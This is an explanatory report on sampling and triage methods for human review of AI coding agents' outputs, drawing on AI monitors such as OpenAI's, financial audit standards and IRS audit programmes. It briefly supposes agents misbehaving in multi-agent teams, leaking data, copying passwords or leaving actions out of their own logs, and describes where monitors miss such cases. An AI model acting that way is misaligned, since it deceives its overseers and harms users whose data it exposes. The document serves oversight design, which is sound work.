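OpenAI has come closest to reading everything its internal coding agents do. Its monitor, an AI model, reads more than 99.9% of their work, including their reasoning and everything they saw. The model was GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI described the system. The more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. In a newer version for long-running work, the user can inspect a session after the monitor has intervened and decide whether the agent may continue.

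OpenAI's monitor is nearly the reverse of auto mode. Auto mode's checker runs before an action and receives very little information, so that the agent can't influence it. OpenAI's monitor receives nearly everything, which helps it interpret what the agent was trying to do but also exposes it to the agent's explanations. No simple rule selects what the monitor reads. People still see only a small part of the work, selected by the model's judgement of severity.

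Cheap rules remain useful even when a model could read every output, partly because they reduce delay. In the tests in *Shall We Approve?*, an AI check typically took 3.2 seconds per command, which adds up to almost nine hours for 10,000 actions. If a cheap rule first passed 93% of them, as the sandbox does in OpenAI's example, checking the rest would take about 38 minutes. This saves time only when checks happen before an action, since nobody has to wait for a monitor that reads the log afterwards.

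Cost is a weaker reason, and it should weaken further as AI models get cheaper. It still matters for teams of agents that pass work to each other, where checking every message can cost more than the work itself. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, choose which messages an AI auditor should read by giving each one a weight:

weight = rounds since the agent's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on the message)

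BRA-Audit places a fixed number of audits where they most reduce the weight that unchecked messages carry in later work. In a set of coordination problems, misbehaving agents cut the team's average score from 0.82 to 0.44. BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.82, while a method that checked every interaction reached 0.84 and used 21% more tokens. The methods differed in how they audited as well as where, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the two cues. But a firm could compute both cues for its own agents without anyone reading the messages.

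A fixed rule also gives a result when a model refuses to read a harmful record, as happened to Zhang and colleagues, or takes too long. Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals, because a timeout is no evidence that an action is unsafe. A firm may also want some actions to wait for a person every time, regardless of the model's verdict. Anthropic's auto mode should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even at the user's request, but an AI model decides which actions fall in that category and can misjudge them. A rule that matches an exact command, or a sandbox without network access, can fail because its author overlooked something, but it treats the same action the same way every time.

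Finally, a simple cue can rank the outputs that a model flags, if the cue is strong enough. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user became more unhappy were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. At the invented firm, a cue that doubled the base rate would lead reviewers to about two risky outputs in 200, compared with one in 200 chosen at random. Irreversibility would be a much stronger cue, because one in six of the firm's irreversible actions is risky. If an AI auditor flagged 600 sessions and people could read only 200, the firm could start with those in which the agent had done something it could not undo.

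## How do financial auditors choose what to examine, and what can a random sample show?

A triage rule sends reviewers to the outputs that look risky, so their findings can't show how many risky outputs the rule missed. Financial auditors have a similar problem, because they give an opinion on a company's accounts after examining a small share of its transactions. Their standards explain what they can conclude about the rest, depending on how they chose the transactions they examined.

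The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries use. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. The two boards' sampling rules are very similar.

### Examining everything, picking items and drawing a sample

Auditors can examine every item in a group, such as all payments above $100,000, pick out items they suspect, or draw a sample. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish text of the international standard, defines sampling as examining only some of the items, with every item having a chance of selection.

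Only a sample supports a conclusion about unexamined items. In an example from PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in those 50 items. The auditor multiplies by 20 and estimates that the whole list is overstated by $60,000. If the auditor had picked the 50 items because they looked suspicious, the same multiplication would probably give far too high a figure. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *ISA 530 (Redrafted) Audit Sampling* therefore does not count picking specific items as sampling.

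Auditors can combine these methods. Under the American standard, they examine every item for which they are unwilling to risk missing an error, such as one large enough to distort the accounts on its own. They then sample from the remaining items and add the two results together.

The invented firm's tree already works partly like this. Reviewers examine every irreversible action and a random 80 of the 280 outputs at the other "review" exit. If they find that 5 of the 80 are risky, they can estimate that about 18 of the 280 are. But auditors may project a sample's results only to the group it came from, and nobody has sampled the 9,600 outputs that the tree passed, so the firm has no evidence about the 12 risky ones among them.

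Some of the auditors' smaller rules would also suit the firm. IAASA warns against examining a block of neighbouring items, because items close together tend to be alike. A reviewer who read the first 200 outputs on Monday morning would be making this mistake. If auditors cannot examine a selected item, for example because a document is lost, and have no other way to check it, they must count it as an error. The firm should likewise count a selected session with no log as risky, because replacing it with a session that has a log could hide the problem the firm is looking for.

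The list being sampled must also be complete. An auditor who samples a company's recorded debts will never find an unrecorded one, so the PCAOB suggests sampling later payments, some of which may settle unrecorded debts. Similarly, a firm that samples from an agent's own log can never select an action the agent left out. It could sample from the database's record of changes instead.

### Red flags for journal entries

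A journal entry is a record that adds to or changes a company's books. Managers who falsify results often do it through journal entries, because they can override the company's checks. Auditors must therefore test some entries for fraud in every audit, even when the managers seem honest.

IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) and PCAOB's *AS 2401* give nearly the same list of warning signs, most of which software can check easily. The right-hand column below lists a possible equivalent of each sign in an agent's work.

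| Red flag in a journal entry | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| It uses an unrelated or seldom-used account | It changes a database that agents rarely touch |
| The person who made it does not normally make entries | The agent does not normally do this kind of task |
| It comes at or after the end of the period, with little or no explanation | It comes just before a release, with no description |
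| It has no account number | It has no link to a task that anyone assigned |
| It contains round numbers or a repeated final digit | None that is obvious |

Auditors must select some entries from the end of the reporting period, when managers often make fraudulent ones, and must consider whether to test the rest of the year too. Beyond that, they use their own judgement about which signs on the list matter and how many justify a closer look. The list has no order or weights, so two auditors could choose quite different entries from the same books.

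Neither standard gives figures for how often flagged entries are fraudulent or how many fraudulent entries show none of the signs. The lists presumably come from experience with discovered frauds, and undiscovered ones may look different. The lists show what the profession thinks is worth checking, which is much weaker evidence than the inspection studies offer.

PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff note aimed mainly at auditors of smaller public companies, reports that inspectors found many deficiencies in journal-entry testing. Some auditors chose their own fraud criteria and then tested none of the entries that met them, or tested only some without a good reason. The invented firm is open to the same criticism, because its tree flags 400 outputs and its people read 200. It should at least write down why the other 200 can go unread. According to the note, some audit firms require a team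 to consult colleagues if it does not test every entry that the software identified, and the invented firm could do the same.

### When software checks every item

Software can check every entry against a list of red flags in minutes, and standard-setters have been adapting their rules to this. The revised fraud standard (IAASB, 2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, mentions automated tools for testing every item in a population, selecting specific items and drawing samples.

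In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) says its new rules on what it calls technology-assisted analysis apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor might use software to list every transaction above a certain amount, or every one that a certain person processed. The PCAOB has clarified that auditors who investigate such items should determine whether the items, individually or together, indicate errors or weak controls. The official notice in the Federal Register (2024) explains that the amendments do not deal specifically with artificial intelligence. The Center for Audit Quality's *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) requests a delay to one paragraph, saying its meaning is too unclear to apply.

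Even when software checks every item, auditors still need a review budget, because a person has to find out which of the flagged items are wrong. IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that some regulators thought the board's earlier guidance would let auditors ignore a very large number of exceptions and go back to sampling when that was less work. These regulators objected that auditors cannot "unsee" what the software has shown them.

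The regulators have a point, but the firm still has a limited number of reviewers. If a rule flags 538 of the firm's outputs and people read a random 200 of them, they can estimate quite well how many of the 538 are risky, but the other 338 flagged outputs will remain unread.

The same catalog raises the question of whether auditors must always understand how a tool reaches its results, or can sometimes just judge whether the results are useful. Auditors could easily understand how a fast-and-frugal tree reaches its results, but probably not how an AI model arrives at a risk score.

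In August 2026, IAASB (2026) proposed a larger revision of its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, with comments due by 15 December. The proposals use general principles rather than rules for particular technologies. IAASB's *Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for final versions.

XRB's *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), a consultation by New Zealand's standard-setter, describes one proposed change as significant. Auditors must currently test the figures directly for every large class of transactions, even where they see little risk. The proposal would replace this requirement with a fuller final evaluation and better documentation. This would save work but remove a safeguard against auditors misjudging where the risk is. A firm that reviewed only the outputs its tree flagged would have no such safeguard.

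### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the firm draws n outputs at random and its reviewers, who for the moment miss nothing, find no risky ones. If the base rate is p, each draw has a chance of 1 − p of being safe, so the chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest base rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

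p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the base rate of errors is about 3/n. In a PCAOB example that doesn't state the formula, an auditor who can tolerate an error rate of 5% and finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate is higher. The formula gives the same 5% for that sample, since 3/60 is 5%.

If the firm used a whole week's review budget on a random sample of 200 outputs and found nothing risky, the upper bound on the rate of risky outputs would be 3/200, or 1.5%. That would still allow for 150 risky outputs a week, three times the true number. A clean sample would also be unsurprising, since at the firm's true base rate, a random 200 would contain no risky output about 37% of the time.

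Audit samples are often small because auditors can tolerate fairly high error rates. The American standard mentions 5% and 10% as limits on how often a company's staff can fail to follow a procedure. The firm's base rate is a tenth of the lower limit, so it needs about ten times as many reviews to draw a conclusion with the same confidence.

The number of items in a large population has almost no effect on the sample size needed, so a firm whose agents produced ten million outputs a week could also establish a bound of 0.5% with about 600 clean reviews. But that bound allows for up to 50,000 risky outputs a week, which may be far more than the firm can tolerate.

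### Estimating a rate or finding a first case

Auditors use attribute sampling to estimate what share of the items in a population have a given attribute. The share in the sample is the best estimate of the share in the population, and the upper bound on the population share rises with the number of cases found. The table shows what the firm could conclude from 600 random reviews, or three weeks' budget, again assuming perfect reviewers.

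| Risky outputs found in 600 | Best estimate of the base rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

At the true base rate of 0.5%, the firm would find three on average. If it found three, it would know little more than that the rate was probably below 1.3%.

Auditors often use attribute sampling to test whether staff followed a procedure, such as approving each payment. A payment without approval may still be correct, so missing approvals are usually more common than wrong payments. The firm could likewise measure how often agents act without a required permission. If that happened in 5% of outputs, a random sample of about 60 would very probably include at least one case. This would give the firm early warning of problems with its controls, but it would not estimate harm.

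Discovery sampling answers a different question: how many items must an auditor examine to have a good chance of finding at least one case, if cases are as common as some critical rate? Auditors use it where a single case, such as a fraud, would justify a full investigation. For a 95% chance, the sample size is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

At a base rate of 0.5%, this gives 598 reviews.

The formula assumes that people recognise a risky output when they see one. PCAOB acknowledges that auditors may overlook errors in documents they examine, but considers that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The evidence on people who review agents' actions does not support that assumption for the firm. If the reviewer detection rate is d, the chance that a random review reveals a risky output falls from p to p × d, and the sample size becomes

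n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p × d)

| Base rate | Reviewers miss nothing | Reviewers detect two thirds | Reviewers detect 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 90 | about 440 |
| 1% | 299 | about 450 | about 2,200 |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 900 | about 4,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,500 | about 22,000 |

With reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the firm would need about 4,400 random reviews, or 22 weeks of its entire review budget, to be reasonably sure of recognising at least one risky output. If such reviewers found nothing risky in 200 outputs, the upper bound on the risky share of the firm's outputs would still be 11%.

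The firm may therefore do better with fewer, more careful random reviews. If running tests and reading the full log raised detection from 13.6% to two thirds, the firm would need about 900 reviews instead of 4,400. Each review could then take nearly five times as long without increasing the total review time. The firm would first have to measure its own detection rate, for example by planting outputs it knows to be risky.

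Auditors also accept smaller samples when other checks have already covered the same ground. PCAOB offers this formula as a guide:

risk allowed in the sample = overall risk allowed ÷ (inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests miss the error)

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error if the company had no controls, and control risk is the chance that its controls fail to stop one. If the auditor accepts a 5% overall risk that a serious error occurs and goes undetected, and assumes that inherent risk is 100%, controls miss half of such errors, and other tests miss 30%, then the sample can have a 33% chance of missing the error. In discovery sampling at a base rate of 0.5%, accepting that chance would reduce the 598 reviews to about 220.

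This works only if each figure is the chance of missing an error that the earlier checks have missed. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed 86% of all dangerous commands but 95% of those the automatic check had let through. A firm that multiplied the overall miss rates of its checks would underestimate its risk.

### Giving larger items a larger chance

In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor draws dollars instead of entries. The method, in its most common form, has four steps:

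1. Imagine all the dollars in the accounts in one long line, entry after entry.
2. Divide the total by the number of draws to get an interval.
3. Choose a random dollar within the first interval, then take the dollar one interval later, and so on to the end.
4. Examine every entry that contains a chosen dollar.

An entry's chance of selection is its value divided by the sampling interval, so an entry at least as large as the interval is always selected. This lets auditors state their conclusion as an amount of money instead of a count of errors.

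For an agent's action, "value" could be the money it moves, the number of customer records it touches, or the number of people who receive its message. Suppose the invented firm's 10,000 outputs touch a total of a million records. With 200 draws, the interval would be 5,000 records. Two outputs touch 192,000 records each, more than the interval, so the firm reviews both. It then spreads the other 198 draws over the remaining 616,000 records, one draw for every 3,111. The last two columns show the average number of reviews.

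| Records touched by each output | Outputs | Reviews in a simple random sample | Reviews when chance grows with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,000 | 160 | 13 |
| 200 | 1,900 | 38 | 122 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 2 | 63 |
| 192,000 | 2 | almost none | 2 |

If reviewers who miss nothing found no problems in the sample, the 3/n bound would apply to records. The firm could be 95% confident that risky outputs had touched no more than 1.5% of the 616,000 records, or about 9,300. A simple random sample would also give a 1.5% bound, but on the share of outputs that were risky, and those few outputs could include the two largest.

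The drawback is that people see only 13 of the 8,000 smallest outputs, and an output that touches no records can never be selected. The firm could fix this by counting every output as at least 100 records. Those 8,000 outputs would then get about 115 of the 200 reviews.

### When one output does most of the harm

Auditors can often assume that the total error comes from many small errors spread through the accounts. Harm from agents may be far more concentrated. Suppose 49 of the firm's 50 risky outputs each cost $1,000 and the last one costs $1 million, for a total of $1,049,000. A random sample of 200 will miss the expensive one in 98% of weeks, and the firm's estimates of the total in those weeks will average about $49,000. In the other 2% of weeks, the firm will multiply the $1 million by 50 and estimate at least $50 million. Over many weeks the estimates will average out to the true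 total, but each one will be far too low or far too high.

In company accounts, too, a few entries can make up most of the total value, so auditors examine all of the largest entries or give them a greater chance of selection. They can do this because each entry's value is recorded. The recorded value also limits overstatement, since a $10,000 entry can be overstated by at most $10,000.

An agent's action has no such limit. Changing one permission touches a single record but could expose every customer's data. Counting the records an action exposes would be a better measure than counting those it touches, but it takes more work, and nobody may know the number in advance if a command runs an unfamiliar script. Value-weighted sampling suits payments and bulk changes to data much better than changes to permissions or code.

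Fraud violates the auditors' assumption in a similar way, since one false entry can account for most of a misstatement. This may be why auditors have to search for suspicious journal entries separately instead of relying on a sample to include them.

### When outputs fail together

Outputs from the same model or the same prompt tend to share faults. A random sample of last week's outputs is still good evidence about last week, because the computer drew each output without regard to the others. Shared faults become a problem when the firm reviews outputs in groups or uses past weeks to predict future ones.

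Suppose reviewers save time by reading ten whole sessions of 20 actions each. They have examined 200 actions, but actions within a session resemble one another. Survey statisticians estimate how much such a sample is worth with this formula:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of actions in each session, and r is the correlation between actions in the same session, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always have the same outcome. With a correlation of 0.2, the 200 actions provide as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 1.5% to about 7%. With a correlation of 1, they provide only as much as ten, and the bound is 26%.

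Prediction can go wrong even when every draw is random. Suppose all the firm's risky outputs come from faulty prompts. On average, one week in ten has a faulty prompt that makes 500 outputs risky, and the other weeks have no risky outputs. The long-run average is still 50 a week. If the firm reviews 200 random outputs a week for three weeks, it has a 73% chance of finding nothing, because that is the chance that all three weeks have no risky outputs. If the risky outputs were spread evenly across weeks, the chance of finding nothing would be 5%.

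More reviews per week would barely help. Even with perfect reviewers, the firm would need 29 weeks at 200 reviews a week to have a 95% chance of finding a bad prompt, and 30 weeks at 60 a week. That chance depends mainly on how many different weeks, prompts and model versions the sample covers. A clean record from an old model is little evidence about a new one, so the firm should start counting again after a change of model.

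Shared faults also make each discovery more useful. IAASA notes that when several errors share a feature, such as location or transaction type, auditors may identify and examine every item with that feature. In a bad week, about 10 of the firm's 200 random reviews would cover a risky output. Even reviewers who recognised only 13.6% of these would catch at least one in about three out of four bad weeks. The firm could then trace the prompt and retrieve all 500 outputs.

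That depends on reviewers not dismissing the error they caught as a fluke. Auditors may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work has made them highly certain that it does not affect the rest of the population.

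## How should a small review budget be divided between flagged and random outputs?

The invented firm uses all 200 of its weekly reviews on outputs that its tree flags. Reviewers find about 25 of the 50 risky outputs, but their results would look the same if the number of risky outputs that the tree fails to flag rose from 12 a week to 100.

To find out what the tree misses, people have to review some of the outputs it passes. Only one in 800 of those is risky, so reviewers will spend nearly all of this time on harmless outputs. By comparison, one in six irreversible actions and about one in 16 of the other flagged outputs are risky.

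A firm that wanted to find as many risky outputs as possible would do no random review. A firm that only wanted the best estimate of the total would do a great deal. The standard formula for dividing a sample between groups is

reviews for a group ∝ size of the group × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of the group that is risky. At the invented firm, this would send about 150 of the 200 reviews to unflagged outputs, and reviewers would find about five risky outputs a week instead of 25. The formula also requires the very shares that the firm is trying to discover. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call it generally infeasible for monitoring a deployed model for this reason.

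### What 40 random reviews cost and reveal

Suppose the firm moves 40 reviews a week from the tree's second "review" exit to random draws from the 9,600 unflagged outputs. People then read 40 of the 280 outputs at that exit instead of 80. The 40 reviews would have found about 2.6 risky outputs a week there, while the random draws find about one every 20 weeks.

The random draws in any one week have a 95% chance of including nothing risky. By the 3/n bound, a clean week shows only that the tree misses fewer than about 700 risky outputs. If all 2,080 draws in a year are clean, the firm can be 95% confident that the tree misses fewer than about 14 a week. If its reviewers recognise only half of the risky outputs they see, the limit is about 28.

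The second and third columns below assume that reviewers miss nothing.

| Random reviews a week | Risky outputs found a week, in total | Found among unflagged outputs in a year | Limit on weekly misses after a clean year | Same limit if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1 | 0 | None | None |
| 20 | 23.9 | 1.3 | 28 | 55 |
| 40 | 22.6 | 2.6 | 14 | 28 |
| 80 | 20.1 | 5.2 | 7 | 14 |

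Beyond 80, random reviews cost more than twice as much, because each one replaces the review of an irreversible action.

If reviewers check 40 random outputs a week and the flags miss 12 risky ones a week, the random reviews will probably find at least one risky output in a year. The chance of finding none is 7% if reviewers recognise every risky output they see, and 27% if they recognise half. Reviewers who recognise all of them would most likely find two or three in the year, and these may be more useful than the estimate. If one of them leads to a new question that catches three more risky outputs every week and flags few safe ones, that improvement justifies the time spent on random reviews.

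### Why a rule can't learn from its own flags

Researchers call outcomes selective labels when a past decision determines which ones are known. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called verification bias. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they will overestimate the share of sick patients their first check catches, because they never test the ones it missed.

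The firm's records would mislead it in the same way. The tree flags 38 of the 50 risky outputs, or 76%. Without random review, though, the records would include only risky outputs that the tree flagged, so its catch rate would appear to be 100%.

Retraining on these records doesn't help. Suppose agents start copying customers' passwords into files inside the project folder. The tree passes the edits and nobody reviews them, so the next tree's training data contain no reviewed examples of them. If the firm counts unreviewed outputs as safe when it retrains, the next tree will even be trained to treat such edits as harmless.

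De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve the problem, even if the records include everything that influenced the original decisions. Many such corrections give extra weight to kinds of cases that are scarce in the sample, which is impossible if a kind of case is missing altogether.

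Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied how insurers choose which claims to investigate. Insurers commonly investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In their simulations, a model trained only on those claims could fail to find the true pattern of fraud, even as the number of investigations grew. When the insurer instead drew claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted risk, the model seemed to learn the right pattern. The theory behind these results is partly conjecture.

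Elaborate scores have the same problem. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that people at OpenAI see only the interactions that the company's monitor flags as problematic. They can therefore find the monitor's false alarms but not its misses.

### Weighting each review by its chance of selection

Once the firm reviews some outputs from every group, it can estimate the total number of risky ones. It can't simply take the share of reviewed outputs that were risky, because reviewers see far more of some groups than others. Instead, each risky output counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

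estimated total = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over all risky outputs found

An unflagged output has a 40 in 9,600 chance of review, so each risky one that reviewers find counts as 240 in the estimate of the total number of risky unflagged outputs. Statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The table shows a plausible year at the firm, assuming reviewers recognize every risky output they review.

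| Group | Reviewed each week | Weight | Risky outputs found in a year | Estimated risky outputs a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 120 of 120 | 1 | 1,040 | 20 |
| Other flagged outputs | 40 of 280 | 7 | 134 | 18 |
| Unflagged outputs | 40 of 9,600 | 240 | 3 | 14 |
| All | 200 of 10,000 | | 1,177 | 52 |

The estimate of 52 is close to the true 50. Without weights, the firm would apply the 11.3% risky rate among reviewed outputs to all outputs and estimate that its agents produce about 1,130 risky outputs a week.

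Large weights make short-run estimates unstable. The firm would estimate about 41 risky outputs in a typical week, but about 281 in a week when it found one among the unflagged outputs it sampled. It should combine results from many weeks before acting on the total. If reviewers recognise only half of the risky outputs, the firm also needs to double the estimate.

### How the US tax authority divides its audits

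The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same two aims: to find people who owe more tax, and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the separate programmes it uses for them.

For ordinary audits, the IRS uses a score called the Discriminant Function (DIF), which makes returns that probably contain large errors more likely to be selected. It also audits a random sample through its National Research Program, with different sampling rates for different groups of taxpayers. These random audits check nearly the whole return, while ordinary ones focus on particular issues.

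The IRS builds DIF from random audits, not from the ones DIF selects, so the score is based on all kinds of returns, including those it would rate as safe. The invented firm could do the same, but 40 random reviews a week would turn up only two or three risky examples a year, so it would also have to use its flagged outputs, with the weights above.

Random audits are expensive and burden honest taxpayers, so it is easy to argue for cutting them. The IRS's research sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the estimates less certain, especially for particular kinds of income or tax credit. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed a large credit for low-income workers, and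 now includes fewer than 500.

The IRS has also changed how it picks the sample. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns from the whole population, using AI models to group them by how much they might reveal about new kinds of error. It chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted a large correction, so even the research programme is now mostly targeted. GAO reports that the IRS adopted this design before fully evaluating it, and that in May 2025 work on a process for validating the models was on hold.

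Old random samples become less useful as behaviour changes. Barry Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS estimate of $696 billion in tax not paid on time for 2022 still draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. EconoTimes reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* that an update due in autumn 2025 had not appeared by 17 November 2026.

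The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, has recommended using audit results to keep refining the agency's AI selection models. The results would show which flagged returns were worth auditing. But without random audits, the IRS would have results only for flagged returns, a problem known as selective labels.

### Choosing audits that find tax and measure it

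Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both aims. They treated tax returns from 2006 to 2014 that had already been randomly audited as the whole population. Each method selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year to "audit", received the results a year later, and then estimated the average error across all returns. For the first two years, every method selected returns at random.

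Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, works in five steps:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method can reserve some audits for the very highest predictions.
3. It sorts the remaining returns into bins with similar predictions.
4. It repeatedly picks a bin, with a higher chance for riskier bins, and then a random return from that bin.
5. It weights each result by one over the return's chance of selection.

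One setting controls how strongly the method favours risky bins, and another sets a minimum chance of selection for every bin. The table shows the results over 20 repetitions. The typical error, calculated here from the two columns before it, is the square root of the estimate's squared average error plus its squared spread.

| How the method chose audits and estimated the total | Tax found | Average error | Spread | Typical error |
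|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% |
| Highest predictions only; model estimates the total | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| 10% at random; model estimates the total | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 10% at random; only those used for the estimate | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, version 1 | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% |
| Adaptive bins, version 2 | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% |

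All the methods except fully random selection found similar amounts of tax, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Measurement therefore gave up little tax revenue. Making one audit in ten random cut the model's average error from 16.4% to 6.1%.

Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bins because the estimates are right on average, which matters to a government agency that must defend its figures. But a single estimate from either version was typically off by a quarter or more. The most accurate single estimates came from auditing 10% at random and using a model to estimate the total, although that method has a bias that more audits may not remove. A firm with no duty to publish unbiased figures might reasonably choose that method.

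The firm's problem is harder than the one in this test. Nearly half of the random audits found an error of at least $200, which gave the model plenty of examples, but a base rate of 0.5% would give it very few. Choosing only the highest predictions also produced some accidental exploration in the test, because the predictions were noisy and the returns changed from year to year. A fixed tree provides no such exploration, because it sends the same kinds of output to review every week.

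### Random audits that missed the evasion

A random sample can only measure what its reviewers notice. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 105,167 random audits of returns from 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that people in most income groups failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, compared with 0.6% for the richest 0.01%.

The rich were hiding income where auditors didn't look. Random audits examined the foreign-account reporting of 98 taxpayers who later came forward under an IRS programme for undeclared offshore accounts, and flagged fewer than five of them. Auditors also rarely checked the books of taxpayers' private businesses. A separate, smaller set of random audits of one common type of business found that about 20% of net income went unreported.

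Targeted audits found far more unpaid tax among the richest 0.01% than random audits did. The IRS audited about 17% of this group each year through its ordinary programmes and found $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone the IRS didn't audit had paid in full, that was at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed. The estimate from random audits was less than 0.05%. That estimate is imprecise because the group is so small, and the offshore comparison also rests on few people, but both findings suggest that the random audits missed unpaid tax. Guyton and colleagues stress that the audit procedures of the time were at fault, not random sampling itself.

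The IRS corrects for evasion that its examiners miss. It compares the results of different examiners, estimates what the best one would have found, and raises the total to match. For 2014 to 2016, this increased estimated underreporting of individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, which implies that examiners found about 52% of the higher figure. But the correction can't cover something that every examiner misses. GAO reports that in a pilot with very high-income returns, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the examiners who do the random audits.

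Similarly, if reviewers recognise half of the risky outputs, the invented firm can double its estimate, but only when they have some chance of recognising each kind. If six of the tree's 12 weekly misses are data leaks that show up only in network logs, reviewers who read finished code won't find them, however many random draws they check. The firm could ask a security specialist to re-examine a few of the random draws with the full logs. If the specialist finds kinds of problems that the reviewers never report, the firm should change how it reviews before it adds more draws.

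### Ways to divide the budget

The easiest policy is to reserve a fixed share, such as the 40 reviews above. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes several ways to use such a reserve, including picking transactions at random and picking those that are hardest for the model to classify. Reviewing the hard cases may improve the model faster, but it can't show how much fraud the model misses, because it leaves out fraud that the model scores as clearly safe.

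The firm would find more risky outputs with a reserve than with the method that Revelas and colleagues propose for insurers. If it drew all 200 reviews at random in proportion to the true risk at each exit, about 48 would go to unflagged outputs and reviewers would find about 18 risky outputs a week. With a reserve of 40, they would find 22.6 a week and review nearly as many unflagged outputs.

When a rule is new, the firm knows least about what it misses and gains most from finding those misses early. The firm could make 80 random reviews a week for the first 13 weeks and about 27 a week after that. Over the year, this gives up the same number of catches as a steady 40 a week. But if the random reviews found no misses in the first 13 weeks, the firm would know that the tree misses fewer than about 28 a week, compared with 55 under the steady plan. The firm should go back to 80 a week when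 it changes the tree or the agents' model.

The random share shouldn't fall to zero, because conditions change. *Take a Chance* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of choosing imports to inspect, using customs records from three countries. As trade patterns shifted, inspecting a mix of suspicious and uncertain items eventually did better than inspecting only the most suspicious. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that adjusts the amount of exploration as the model's performance and the data change. The four countries in its tests each needed a different amount, so the 10% that worked for tax returns is not a general rule.

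The firm can also review a larger share of the unflagged outputs in groups where a miss would do the most harm. Each week, its tree passes 9,000 outputs that stay inside the project folder, where developers can usually undo the damage, and 600 that reach outside it on a target the user named. Each group has six risky outputs. A plain random draw would assign only two or three of the 40 reviews to the group of 600. If the firm reviews 20 outputs from each group instead, perfect reviewers would find about 11 risky unflagged outputs a year, up from 2.6. The weights become 30 for the smaller group and 450 for the larger. But the firm learns less about the larger group. If a year of reviews found no risky outputs there, the upper bound on that group's weekly misses would be 26, compared with 14 under the plain draw.

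An elaborate score can also guide the random draws within each group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro divided cases into groups, drew likely errors more often, and weighted the results. On a set of handwritten digits where the model got about 1% wrong, 100 reviews chosen this way gave an estimate with about one ninth the mean squared error of a plain random sample, which would need roughly 900 reviews to match it. The gain was only 1.65 times on breast-cancer data and 1.42 times on credit defaults. On the cancer data, a badly matched score used without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling. The tests assumed that reviewers made no mistakes.

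Varying the review rate between groups may also save few reviews when risk isn't rare or the groups are similar. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examined how many human ratings a team needs alongside an AI judge. Even when the judge predicted people's ratings well in one group and badly in the other, reviewing the groups at different rates reduced human reviews by at most 12.9%.

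### When the budget is too small

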